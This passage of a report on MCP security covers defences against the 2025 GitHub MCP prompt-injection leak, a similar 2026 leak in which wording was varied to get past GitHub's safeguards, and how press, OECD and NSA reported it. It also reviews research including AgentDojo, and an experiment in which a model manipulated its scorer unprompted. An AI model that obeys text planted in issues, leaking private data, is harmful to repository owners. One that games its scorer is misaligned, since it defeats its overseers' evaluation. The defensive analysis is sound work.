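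A less burdensome approach is to ask the owner for approval only before the agent publishes something. Commenters suggested that the server could request confirmation for any write to a public repository, or keep a pull request private until the owner had reviewed it. Either measure would have interrupted the last step of the attack. The owner would have had to check one text instead of a long series of calls, but would still have had to notice the private details in it.

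### One repository per session

Invariant Labs recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. A program outside the model compares the repository named in each call with those in earlier calls, and blocks the call if they differ. Under this rule, Claude could not have read the private repositories after fetching issues from the Pac-Man repository.

The rule does not depend on recognising an attack or on the model's judgement, so clever wording cannot defeat it. Willison was "deeply suspicious" of products that claim to detect, say, 95 per cent of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. That criticism does not apply to a fixed rule like this one, even though Invariant Labs offered it as part of a commercial product.

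The rule would also prevent legitimate work across repositories, such as fixing a bug in both a public library and a private product. The user could switch repositories by starting a new session, but the agent would lose what it had learned in the old one. The rule also needs to cover searches, because a search that names no repository can return results from many of them and might reveal the names of private projects.

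The commenter miki123211 proposed a more flexible rule that would allow an agent at most two parts of the trifecta in one session. The agent could then work across several private repositories, as long as it read nothing from outsiders or had no way to send data out. The commenter added that MCP provided no way to enforce this rule. Someone has to classify every tool and data source, and a mistake could reopen the leak.

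### Scanning for secrets

On 13 August 2025, GitHub announced that the version of the server it hosts would scan the inputs of all tool calls involving public repositories. If the scan finds a secret, such as a password or access key, the server blocks the call. The user can usually override the block. The protection is free and, according to GitHub, on by default.

This feature acts on the last step, when the agent publishes the data. It could stop an agent from posting a stolen key that might give an attacker access to many other systems. It would not have stopped the pull request in the demonstration, because project names, a salary and a plan to move abroad do not look like credentials. GitHub acknowledged that the feature "won't stop non-secret data leaks".

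The scan causes users little trouble beyond an occasional false alarm, largely because it looks for a narrow class of text, often with a recognisable format. Identifying all private information would require knowing what each owner considers private. For example, a salary that is confidential in one repository may be part of a job advertisement in another.

### What GitHub has changed since

GitHub has added several other protections since August 2025. Those that are on by default would not have stopped the demonstration, and those that might have are optional:

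| Change | Date | On by default? | Effect on the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret scanning | August 2025 | Yes | None, as no credentials leaked |
| Removal of hidden text | December 2025 | Yes | None, as the request was visible |
| Lockdown mode | December 2025 | No | Might hide the attacker's issue |
| Hiding tools a token cannot use | January 2026 | Yes | None with a broad token |
| Labels for private and untrusted data | 2026 | No | Could block the pull request |

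When GitHub (2025) introduced lockdown mode, it also made the server remove invisible characters and other content that a person viewing an issue would not see. This makes it harder to hide an attack from the owner, but the attacker in the demonstration did not hide anything.

In public repositories, lockdown mode filters out text written by people who don't have permission to change the code. DevClass called a similar filter, proposed soon after the disclosure, "interesting but crude" because it would also remove many useful contributions. GitHub advises users to turn lockdown mode off for tasks that require the agent to read what strangers write, such as sorting issues and detecting spam. Looking through a public project's open issues, as the owner asked Claude to do, is a similar task.

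It is also unclear whether lockdown mode covers the call that started the leak. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner described their attack as starting when the agent requested all of a repository's issues. In the June 2026 instructions for its server, GitHub lists the tools that lockdown mode affects, including those that read a single issue or its comments, but does not list the tool that returns all of a repository's issues.

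Lockdown mode can also block too much. In Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), the tester tried to read two issues in a repository where they were not a collaborator. The server refused both, even though one came from an apparently trusted author, because the tester's token did not let it check the authors' permissions. Lockdown mode may therefore suit people protecting their own projects better than people reading someone else's.

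The mode has also had ordinary programming flaws, including two that updating the server fixes. Aikido (2026) reported that versions before 1.0.3 could misjudge who had permission to change the code, which might let an outsider's text through. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), in versions before 1.1.2, servers shared by several people could check permissions with the first user's credentials instead of the current user's.

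GitHub has also tried to make narrow access easier. Since January 2026, it has automatically hidden tools that an older "classic" token lacks permission to use. But the permission these tokens need for work on private code covers every repository the user can access, so hiding tools does not separate one project from another. GitHub's instructions for the server recommend granting only the necessary permissions and using different tokens for different projects. In October 2026, GitHub was still adding features to help developers move away from classic tokens and request fewer sensitive permissions.

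Users can also run the server in read-only mode, which lets an agent read issues and code but not push changes. This would have prevented the public pull request, but it would also have kept the agent from fixing anything, and the data might still leak through another server.

The most direct response to the May 2025 attack is information-flow control, which Microsoft and GitHub have built into experimental software. The server labels each result as public or private, and as trusted or untrusted. The client tracks the labels of everything that enters the context and checks them before every call. In the demonstration, the attacker's issue would have made the context untrusted, and the owner's files would have made it private. A rule against posting publicly from a context with both labels would have blocked the pull request, regardless of the model's output.

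Unlike the one-repository rule, this allows an agent to combine public and private code until it tries to publish something. But the labels apply to the whole context, so after reading a private file, the agent might need permission even to post a harmless reply to a bug report. According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, GitHub deliberately treats an entire search result as private if it contains a single private item, because items that share a context "can be copied anywhere together".

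The labels have no effect unless the client enforces them. Microsoft describes experimental enforcement in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, but users have to turn it on separately. It covers only some of the GitHub server's tools and does not support other servers. Someone who connects the GitHub server to a client that doesn't enforce the labels still depends mainly on the token, the approval dialogs and the model's resistance to the attack.

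### A similar leak in 2026

In July 2026, *GitLost*, by Sasi Levi of the security company Noma Labs, demonstrated a very similar leak in another GitHub product, Agentic Workflows, which runs an AI agent automatically when something happens in a repository. Levi set up a workflow that read newly assigned issues, could read other repositories in the same organisation, and replied with public comments.

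The test issue looked like a routine request from a sales executive. After an automatic process assigned it, the agent read the README files of a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment. Levi had to try different wordings to get past GitHub's safeguards. The repositories belonged to the researchers, as in the 2025 case.

This workflow had all three parts of the trifecta, and no one was there to approve its calls. Restricting it to its own repository would have prevented the leak, so the objection about excessive access applies here too. According to The Next Web's *GitLost*, Noma Labs said the flaw could not be fixed in code. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner had made a similar point about the MCP server.

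Agentic Workflows can also filter content by how much the repository's maintainers trust its author. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains that maintainers can limit an agent to approved authors, or approve an outsider's issue by adding a label or an emoji. An agent limited this way should not see an outsider's issue until someone has reviewed it. But GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter cannot prevent leaks between repositories. The system tracks where private data goes but does not yet stop an agent from sending it somewhere public.

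## How the reports reached the public and governments

Several news sites wrote about the GitHub demonstration within a day of its publication. The April findings had spread more slowly, through personal blogs and a programmers' forum. Invariant Labs had published most of the attacks discussed there.

### From a company notice to the press

Invariant Labs began its notice of 1 April 2025 by announcing "a critical vulnerability in the Model Context Protocol". Beurer-Kellner described the same experiments more mildly on his personal site (lbeurerkellner, 2025). He presented tool descriptions as an underappreciated route for prompt injection, and pointed out that nobody had injected or executed any code, since the model had only followed the text it received.

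On 6 April, Elena Cross published *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security* on DEV Community, a site where programmers post articles. The title is a joke, since "MCP" has no S. Cross listed four problems: tool poisoning, rug pulls, tool shadowing and command injection. The last is an ordinary programming mistake in which a program passes unchecked text to the computer's command line. Cross cited the security company Equixly, which had found this mistake in more than 43 per cent of the MCP servers it tested.

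The Hacker News thread where programmers argued about privilege boundaries was about this article. In *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, Beurer-Kellner wrote that Cross had cited attack scenarios his team "originally described" in its notice, and named the three that did not come from Equixly. So although the article brought the findings to more readers, it did not independently confirm them.

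Willison responded to Cross on 9 April and added the WhatsApp demonstration from two days earlier. Cross had listed command injection together with attacks that worked through the model, but Willison separated them. He wrote that developers could easily fix command injection, while the attacks through the model were "much more insidious". He included the post in a series on prompt injection, which he said people had known about for more than two and a half years, and admitted that he did not know what to suggest.

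Some people who spread the warning also had products to promote. Cross ended her article by proposing a scanner of her own. Five days later, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) launched a scanner for tool poisoning and rug pulls.

Other security companies took up the subject later in April. On 21 April, Trail of Bits called line jumping an "alarming vulnerability". On 30 April, The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate How MCP Prompt Injection Can Be Used* (2025) covered a report by the security company Tenable, which found that defenders could use the same techniques to build security tools or identify malicious ones. (The Hacker News is a security news site and has no connection with the forum.)

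News of the GitHub case spread faster. Willison linked to Invariant Labs' post on 26 May, the day it appeared, and called the method an "exploit". DevClass and several security sites reported the case on 27 May.

### What the words implied

These accounts described similar attacks in different terms, and each term suggested a different cause and remedy:

| Term | Suggested cause | Suggested remedy |
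|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A defect in a product or standard | A patch from whoever maintains it |
| Supply chain problem | A supplier who changes the software | Fixed versions and checks for tampering |
| Attack or exploit | An outsider who plants text | Defences against that outsider |
| Prompt injection | Models that trust any convincing text | No complete remedy, so limits on the agent |
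| Architectural issue | The way an agent combines access with outside text | Rules on where data can go |

The word "vulnerability" did not quite fit the GitHub case, since there was no faulty code to patch. *Exfil through an approved tool*, a case page by akhilesharora for a small security project, lists no entry for the leak in the public CVE catalogue and no response from GitHub that the author could find. A company that learned of threats only from that catalogue would not have heard about the leak. When GitHub introduced secret scanning in August 2025, it said the feature would help against prompt injection by cutting off "a common exfiltration path". This was a claim to close one route for stolen data, which is more modest than patching a vulnerability.

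Invariant Labs introduced the supply chain comparison, likening rug pulls, in which a server changes after users approve it, to malicious packages on PyPI, the main library of Python code. In *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, Cross called rug pulls "the supply chain problem all over again" and advised developers to pin the versions of their servers and tools. The comparison does not fit the GitHub leak, in which the server was genuine and unchanged.

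In the Hacker News thread about Invariant Labs' GitHub post, programmers disputed the word "attack". One commenter, mirzap, blamed the user for granting access and argued that the word made no sense. Another, krisoft, answered that an attack does not have to be surprising to be an attack. A third, joshmlewis, saw the post as a clever prompt injection combined with "viral" marketing. Beurer-Kellner defended the report as an educational resource.

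Commenters mostly chose which word to use based on whether they blamed the user or the stranger who filed the issue, even though both sides could agree on every step of the demonstration.

### Where reports overstated the GitHub case

The confusion about GitHub's server began with Invariant Labs, which introduced its findings as "a critical vulnerability with the official GitHub MCP server" and explained only much further down that the server's code was not at fault.

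Many headlines reflected only the opening. Cyware relayed a GBHackers report as *Critical GitHub MCP Server Vulnerability Allows Unauthorized Access to Private Repositories* (2025) and filed it under "Malware and Vulnerabilities". Cyber Security News' headline, *GitHub MCP Server Vulnerability Let Attackers Access Private Repositories*, used the past tense, as if real attackers had got in. The article itself was better, as it mentioned the proof of concept and explained that the method exploited users' trust in their agents, not a traditional software flaw. But it listed the owner's physical address among the leaked details, whereas Invariant Labs had reported only a plan to move to South America.

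The security company Rewterz made a similar mistake. Its *GitHub MCP Server Flaw Allowed Unauthorized Access to Private Repositories* (2025) also lists addresses among the leaked information. It advises readers to work with the server's maintainers on patches, which follows from calling the problem a server flaw. Most of its other advice, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent opens private repositories, would have helped.

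Other outlets described the case more carefully. DevClass wrote in its headline that there was "no obvious fix" and in the article that everything was "working as designed". BeyondMachines (2025) advised giving an assistant access only to the repositories it needed. Simon Maple, writing for the software company Tessl, recommended treating public text on GitHub with the same suspicion as anything a user types into an app.

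heise online did not blame the server's code, but it criticised MCP for putting session identifiers in web addresses and for its poor specifications for authentication. These may be real weaknesses, but they played no part in the leak. The owner had properly authorised the server, and the attacker never needed to log in as anyone else.

The most seriously exaggerated reports described the demonstration as an actual theft. Rankiteo, a site that rates companies' security, gave the case a severity of 85 and described it as an "Attack with significant impact with customers data leaks". No customer had lost data, and the leaked details came from the account Invariant Labs used for its demonstration.

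Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) went further on 14 August, in an instalment about the Pac-Man repository. Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, introduced the series as a collection of real incidents in which "Hackers broke into actual companies, stole important data". It credited Invariant Labs with discovering the attack and referred to its "demonstration", but also wrote of "stolen data" and listed what "the attackers now have". It recommended its own product, MCP Gateway, with a script that enforces the limit of one repository per session that Invariant Labs had proposed.

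### Incident databases and the OWASP list

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, holds an abridged copy of Invariant Labs' GitHub post as report 5264. The copy still identifies the repositories as demonstrations. It omits some of the company's advertising and the section arguing that model alignment is not enough to prevent such attacks. The page has no assessment by the database's editors, so the listing does not mean that they judged the case to be a real theft.

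The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it might. An entry from May 2025, OECD's *GitLab Duo AI Vulnerability Exposes Source Code and Confidential Data* (2025), covers a demonstration similar to the GitHub one on the AI assistant of GitLab, a rival code-hosting service, and makes clear that researchers carried it out. The entry also carries warnings that AI generated the summary and that the monitor's information should not be reported as the OECD's official view.

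The monitor drew a firmer conclusion about MCP in June, after an analysis found hundreds of badly configured servers. OECD's *Widespread Vulnerabilities in AI MCP Servers Expose Organizations to Security Risks* (2025) classes the finding as an incident on the grounds that misuse "has already occurred or is ongoing, as hundreds of servers are affected". But a badly configured server only gives an attacker an opportunity, and the entry cites no evidence that anyone took it. The monitor's conclusion about another article on misconfigured servers, that the weaknesses "could plausibly lead" to incidents, is a better description.

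OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software security risks, has drafted a list for MCP. OWASP still describes the project as a beta release. Its ten categories are:

1. leaked credentials
2. permissions that grow too broad
3. tool poisoning
4. supply chain attacks
5. command injection
6. prompt injection
7. weak authentication and authorization
8. missing logs
9. unapproved servers
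10. context shared too widely

OWASP uses two of the researchers' terms differently. It counts compromised tools and outputs as tool poisoning, whereas Invariant Labs used the term only for malicious tool descriptions. Its "shadow MCP servers" are servers that employees install without their organisation's approval, and are unrelated to tool shadowing.

The list treats tool poisoning and prompt injection as separate risks, although Invariant Labs introduced tool poisoning as a form of prompt injection. The GitHub leak fits at least three categories because it involved excessive permissions, a planted instruction and private data in the same context as public text. This overlap is reasonable in a checklist but makes the list less useful for counting cases, because two people could file the same demonstration under different categories.

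### The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

In September 2025, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine best known for warning about nuclear war, published *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025). Olvera wrote that Anthropic had designed MCP to connect a desktop application to local files and simple tools, and that people were now using it for far more.

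Olvera did not mention tool poisoning or any of Invariant Labs' demonstrations, and concentrated on other risks. Samuel Colvin, a volunteer maintainer of MCP's Python software, conceded that its developers "could have been more deliberate" about authentication. Jason Keirstead of the security company Simbian worried that a large employer could not trace which person or agent had made a decision. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, was concerned about privacy and about agents relying on illegal stereotypes, for example when recommending a neighbourhood to live in.

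Keirstead described defences that included lists of approved servers, network monitoring, and security tools placed between agents and the systems they use. An approved list would probably have included GitHub's official server.

Olvera also reported that cybersecurity companies announced about a dozen products that used MCP at the RSA Conference, a leading security event, in April 2025. Some of the industry's researchers were publishing attacks on the protocol that same month.

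### The National Security Agency's guidance

The NSA (2026) released its guidance on MCP on 20 May, almost 14 months after the first notice. The NSA is a US intelligence agency that also helps protect military and other sensitive government systems. Its Artificial Intelligence Security Center wrote the document for organisations that use MCP where a failure would be serious.

The NSA concluded that MCP was promising but still maturing, and that its security was "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". It advised caution but did not tell organisations to avoid the protocol. It said developers had to close several gaps before anyone could use MCP with confidence in security-critical systems.

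The agency still considered established measures such as authentication, authorization and input validation necessary. But it identified three risks that existing cyber defences do not adequately address:

- **Dynamic tool invocation.** Agents can call new tools on their own while they are running.
- **Implicit trust relationships.** One agent may assume that another's output is valid without checking it.
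- **Context sharing.** Information can leak or become mixed up between tasks when contexts overlap or last a long time.

The NSA said organisations should not treat these as isolated problems that they can patch "at the interface or endpoint level". It called for changes throughout a system's life, from protocol design to long-term monitoring. It also said that agents may interpret the same request differently depending on what is already in their context, which an attacker could exploit by preparing that context in advance.

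The NSA retold the WhatsApp and GitHub cases in a section on "real-world" security issues, which it defined as risks that someone had identified or exploited. This definition covers both demonstrations and actual attacks. The NSA's account of the WhatsApp case clearly credits researchers with the demonstration and correctly explains the malicious server's role.

The NSA's description of the GitHub leak is much less accurate. The NSA wrote that a lack of detailed access controls had allowed "malicious or compromised tools" to copy private content into public repositories. It cited Invariant Labs, whose main point was that the leak happened with fully trusted tools. The NSA didn't mention the researchers or the GitHub issue that contained the attacker's request. It also presented blanket access as unavoidable, although GitHub offered fine-grained tokens. Someone who read only the NSA's version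 might wrongly conclude that inspecting the server for malicious code would have prevented the leak.

The NSA's recommendations would have had mixed results against the 2025 demonstrations. Separating tools that handle public data from those that reach sensitive data would have stopped the GitHub leak. Treating every tool output as untrusted and checking it for planted instructions might have caught the GitHub issue and the malicious WhatsApp message.

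Other recommendations would have helped less. A digital signature can prove that a message came from GitHub's server, but the attacker's issue did come through that server. The NSA also suggested restricting which outside addresses a system can connect to. Both leaks used services the user had deliberately connected, so these connections would have looked legitimate.

The agency's main recommendations cover choosing servers, separating data, restricting tools, and monitoring, but not how developers train their models.

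The NSA wrote that security professionals were "beginning to raise concerns" about MCP, and credited Docker with bringing "much needed visibility" to it. The Docker article it cited is part of the Horror Stories series, which Docker had advertised as accounts of real break-ins. The NSA also cited Invariant Labs' posts on WhatsApp, GitHub and toxic agent flows, but not the company's notice of 1 April 2025.

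## Why vulnerability researchers spoke first

Most of the early warnings about MCP came from people who look for security flaws, including the teams at Invariant Labs, Leidos and Trail of Bits. Alignment researchers also had reason to care about assistants that follow strangers' instructions, because they try to make AI systems pursue what developers and users intend. But none of the best-known disclosures of April and May 2025 came from a group known mainly for alignment.

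Four explanations are plausible, and all of them may be partly true:

- Security researchers had studied prompt injection since 2022.
- They could test a released product quickly and publish a single working example.
- Invariant Labs had protection to sell.
- Alignment researchers were mostly studying other dangers.

Good evidence supports the facts behind each explanation, but how much each affected who published first is largely inference. The premise that vulnerability researchers spoke first also needs checking, because some alignment researchers were working on the same weakness before MCP existed.

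### Prompt injection research before MCP

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples of a failure in GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. He asked the model to translate text that contained an order to ignore the request and output something else, and the model obeyed the order. A day later, Willison (2022) named the method "prompt injection", after SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and called it "a form of security exploit". He did not claim to have discovered it, and he linked to a recent academic paper on the issue.

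Programmers heard about prompt injection as a security flaw from the start. Willison hoped to fix it the way SQL injection is fixed, by sending instructions and data to the model in separate fields. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already separated them and was still susceptible. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), written four days after his first article on the subject, Willison described himself as a "security-minded engineer" who knew how to beat SQL injection but not prompt injection. By April 2023, he considered the SQL remedy extremely difficult, if not impossible, to apply to the models of the time.

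Greshake and colleagues, some of whom worked at a German research centre for information security, brought the subject into academic computer security in 2023. They sorted the dangers of indirect prompt injection into existing categories of cyber threat, such as data theft, fraud, intrusion and malware. They compared processing a stranger's text to running a stranger's code. They also expected attacks on assistants that read and send email, including messages that would spread from user to user like a computer worm. They thought machine-learning security researchers might have overlooked such attacks, which require little technical skill.

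Their paper appeared in the proceedings of a workshop on AI and security. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a later paper on defending language models, cites Florian Tramèr as one of the proceedings' editors. Tramèr is a computer science professor at ETH Zurich, the Swiss university where Invariant Labs began, and Invariant Labs lists him as an adviser.

In June 2024, Tramèr and five others published *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024), a standard test for these attacks. It simulated an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, and included 97 ordinary tasks for an agent, such as summarising appointments or paying a bill. The researchers paired each task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which produced 629 test cases. The attacker's text was in data that a tool returned, such as an email in the user's inbox. A program scored each case by checking what had changed,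 such as whether the agent had sent an email the attacker wanted sent. The researchers did not use another model as the judge, because the planted text might have fooled it too.

The attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25 per cent of cases, and in 8 per cent when the researchers added a program to detect them. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues thought this might be because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried.

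Three of the six authors also worked at Invariant Labs, including Beurer-Kellner and Fischer, who published the tool poisoning notice ten months later. By then they had a method for planting text, a way to measure the result, and evidence that better models would not necessarily solve the problem.

Tool poisoning was a small extension of the attacks in *AgentDojo*. In *AgentDojo*, the researchers wrote the tool descriptions, and the attacker controlled only the data that tools returned. MCP let outsiders write the descriptions too, so an attacker could put the same kind of text there. The poisoned adding tool resembled the standard attack in *AgentDojo*, called "Important message". Both presented their instructions as important and told the model to do something for the attacker before the user's task.

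The shared authorship is documented. The earlier work very probably led to the later discovery, but this is an inference. That link explains who found the flaw better than it explains the timing, because Iqbal and colleagues had considered malicious plugins for ChatGPT in 2023, and MCP had been public for four months before Invariant Labs published its notice.

### Quick tests and short reports

Anyone could test MCP after Anthropic released it in November 2024. Researchers did not need access to the model's internals or permission from its maker.

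People had attacked released products just as quickly in 2022. Three days after Willison named prompt injection, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users immediately began putting instructions in their posts, and one got the bot to threaten to overthrow the president.

Invariant Labs also worked fast, judging by its publication dates. It published the first notice and both WhatsApp demonstrations within nine days, and the GitHub attack four days after Anthropic released the model used in it. The researchers may have designed that attack earlier with another model, but they ran the published version within those four days.

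Security researchers can also publish a result like this with little further work, because a disclosure needs only one working example. The 1 April notice gave no success rate, whereas *AgentDojo* covered ten models and hundreds of test cases. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer worked on both, so the difference in scale has more to do with the type of publication than with who wrote it.

Research on AI safety can take much longer to appear. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) surveyed the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact. It had 44 authors, working under the Cooperative AI Foundation. Some of its case studies came from a hackathon in 2023, but the report did not appear until February 2025. The experiments were small. In one, the researchers trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, then simulated an ambulance approaching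 from behind. The two models blocked its path in 31 of 40 simulations, often because they chose different sides to move to.

This comparison is limited because a survey of a whole field naturally takes longer than a warning about one product. Alignment researchers can also publish quickly, since many of them write blog posts, and nothing about MCP prevented them from running the same tests. Invariant's speed is documented, but the idea that alignment researchers' publishing habits held them back is an inference.

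MCP's growing popularity probably explains the timing better than either group's habits do. The notice came six days after OpenAI announced support for MCP. Willison wrote on 9 April that the security implications were becoming clearer as more people experimented with it. A flaw in a widely used product also earns a researcher more attention than one in an obscure product. But MCP's popularity would have attracted alignment researchers too, so it does not explain why security researchers spoke first.

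### A company with protection to sell

Invariant Labs was already planning to sell protection for AI agents before MCP existed. The company became an official spin-off of ETH Zurich in August 2024, three months before Anthropic released the protocol. Fischer (2024) wrote in *ETH Spin-Off* that the company would apply its founders' research to the security of AI agents and build products to safeguard them. That autumn, its *Careers* page gave its mission as making agents "secure, trustworthy and reliable".

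A popular standard with a visible weakness was therefore good for business. Invariant Labs launched an open-source scanner ten days after its first notice, but the launch post also invited readers to sign up for early access to Guardrails, a security platform that the company said went "beyond just scanning". The scanner sent the names and descriptions of users' tools to Invariant Labs, which, for its security research, kept data on how the descriptions changed.

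On 24 June 2025, twelve weeks after the notice, Snyk announced that it had bought Invariant Labs. Snyk sells software that helps developers find security flaws. Snyk (2025) credited Invariant Labs with discovering and naming "tool poisoning" and "MCP rug pulls", and said the purchase would strengthen its own research group. SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025) described the company as a pioneer in protecting against tool poisoning and reported that the price was undisclosed.

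The disclosures were part of what made Invariant Labs attractive to Snyk, or at least part of how Snyk presented the purchase. This does not prove that Invariant Labs published them to find a buyer. Snyk might have been interested without them, since it had earlier bought DeepCode, another listed spin-off of ETH SRI, the research group that Invariant Labs came from.

The commercial explanation fits the other early critics less well. Willison had been writing about prompt injection since 2022 and had no scanner to sell. Radosevich and Halloran worked for Leidos, a defence contractor, and released their scanner along with their research. Trail of Bits, a security company, benefits from a reputation for finding flaws, but it did not release its protective wrapper until three months after its article on line jumping.

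Invariant's commercial interest is well documented, and it may explain why the company publicised its findings so energetically and called the flaw "critical". Its researchers knew where to look because they had been studying prompt injection before there was an MCP product to sell. Other researchers reproduced the main attack, so the company's commercial interest does not make the findings less reliable.

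### What alignment researchers were worried about

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a March 2023 essay from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, people in AI safety had often assumed that systems would become robust naturally as they became more capable. Someone who believed this would have had little reason to work on prompt injection, because they would have expected better models to solve it eventually.

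The FAR.AI researchers disagreed with this assumption. Their main evidence came from KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. They trained an opponent to exploit its weaknesses, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97 per cent of its games. The researchers put the chance of solving robustness before AI transforms society at 20 per cent and the chance that nobody ever solves it at 35 per cent, though they described both figures as subjective.

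But the FAR.AI researchers were most worried about attacks by an AI system itself, rather than by an outsider as in the MCP demonstrations. Many plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on helper models, which might rate its answers during training or check it for hidden problems. They feared that the main system would learn to exploit the helpers' mistakes. For example, a helper trained to predict which answers people prefer sometimes gives high scores to gibberish, so a system trained to earn high scores might learn to produce gibberish.

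In the essay, the FAR.AI researchers did write that an outsider could make even a well-intentioned AI system dangerous by tricking it into acting against people's interests, which is close to what happened in the MCP demonstrations. But they considered it "challenging but solvable" to protect the forerunners of transformative AI from outside attackers. Developers could train such a system on a network with no connection to the outside world, or restrict who could use it. Instead, AI companies later used MCP to connect their assistants to many outside sources.

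The researchers also gave a practical reason in the essay for leaving robustness to others. Many people in machine learning already worked on it, they wrote, and had made only modest progress. They preferred to look for alignment methods that would work even if the models remained vulnerable, because few people were studying those. An alignment researcher who reasoned this way could have taken prompt injection seriously and still decided to work on something else.

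Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that the vast majority of AI safety research had dealt with a single AI system, often with a single human. The MCP attacks involve at least one more person, the attacker.

One of their experiments shows that safety researchers did study prompt injection, but with a model as the attacker. The researchers trained a small model on documents that mentioned how planted instructions can manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. Without being asked, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 per cent of cases when told that the scorer was another model, but never when told that the scorer was human.

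These two accounts are the best evidence for the fourth explanation, but both come from researchers who wanted the field to broaden its interests and so had reason to emphasise how narrow it was. They also give examples or general impressions, not a count of publications. They document what some leading safety researchers thought of their own field. The claim that these priorities kept alignment researchers from examining MCP is an inference.

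### Did alignment researchers really come later?

OpenAI had worked on a closely related problem a year before the MCP disclosures. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) opens with the example of an assistant that reads a stranger's email and follows its instructions to forward every message in the user's inbox. OpenAI's solution was to train a model to rank instructions by source, with the application developer's first, the user's second, and any in a tool's output last.

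The researchers called a lower-ranking instruction "aligned" if it was consistent with the higher-ranking ones and "misaligned" if it was not. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars, a user's request to speak Spanish is aligned, but an order to sell a car for a dollar is not. For most misaligned instructions, the researchers trained the model to respond as if it had never seen them. To generate realistic attacks, they trained a second model to write instructions that would confuse the first, then inserted those instructions into search results.

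They tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model resisted attacks much better, including some types that were not in its training, but it also refused or ignored some harmless requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the idea to five levels, calls the method the first training-based response to prompt injection.

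This work belongs to both alignment and computer security. Wallace and colleagues trained a model to do what its developers and users intend, which is the aim of alignment, and part of the training used human feedback, a standard alignment technique. They took the idea of ranked privileges from computer security, and compared existing models to an operating system that lets every program run with full control of the machine.

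The training described in "The Instruction Hierarchy" did not cover the weakness that Invariant Labs later found. For attacks through tools, the researchers trained the model only on web browsing, leaving out other tools to test whether the defense would carry over to them. They also treated the list of available tools as part of the developer's instructions, which ranked highest. This was reasonable in April 2024, when they assumed that only the developer could write those instructions. Seven months later, MCP made it easy for outsiders to supply tool descriptions. If a client put these among the developer's instructions, a model trained this way could give a stranger's text priority over the user's.

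A February 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, published before any of the disclosures, came closer to addressing MCP itself. Its authors included people affiliated with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The report cites the protocol twice, once as an example of how models are getting better at using other software and once among several new proposals for how agents might communicate. It recommends building security into such protocols, for example by limiting what agents can access and isolating them from one another. It also warns that attackers could use a person's AI agent to extract private information or make the agent act against that person's wishes.

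This fairly describes, in general terms, what Invariant Labs demonstrated in April. But the report contains no test of MCP and does not identify tool descriptions as a means of attack, so a developer who read it would have learned that agents could be vulnerable without learning that a tool for adding numbers could steal a private key.

The two fields also shared people and money. Tramèr, who worked on *AgentDojo*, led a project with a $130,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on the risks of advanced AI. The project was to test whether AI agents can devise adversarial attacks that defeat published defences, and did not concern MCP.

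Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025) reports that *AgentDojo* won $50,000 from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. The competition was for benchmarks that help reduce harm from AI, and covered security and robustness as well as alignment. Invariant Labs announced the prize four weeks after the tool poisoning notice, but the prize was for work from 2024.

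A large public contest also brought the fields together. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes how participants tried to make agents break the rules their operators had set. Over one month, they submitted 1.8 million prompt injection attacks on agents based on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote the paper. According to Gray Swan, the security company that ran the contest with the UK AI Security Institute, the sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper appeared at a conference late in 2025, so it is better evidence of how closely the fields worked together that year than of what alignment researchers knew before April.

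Invariant Labs did not consistently present itself as a security company either. At the end of the notice of 1 April, it described its work as part of a broader mission to ensure that agents are "aligned with human values and ethical principles". When it announced the prize, it said it was rooted in academic research on AI safety. Snyk, which sells security products, called it an AI security research firm. Such descriptions are partly marketing, and a company can easily adapt them to its audience. The researchers' earlier work is better evidence, and nearly all their publications on agents concerned outside attackers.

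Security researchers appear to have been the first to publish working attacks on MCP, but whether they spoke first depends on whether earlier work on agent security counts. OpenAI had already trained models to resist instructions from strangers, and Hammond and colleagues had called for secure agent protocols. Even the claim that security researchers were first on MCP is provisional, because alignment researchers often discuss new ideas in forum posts, comments and internal documents. One of them may have warned about MCP before April 2025 without attracting much attention.

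## Where the security description fits and where it falls short

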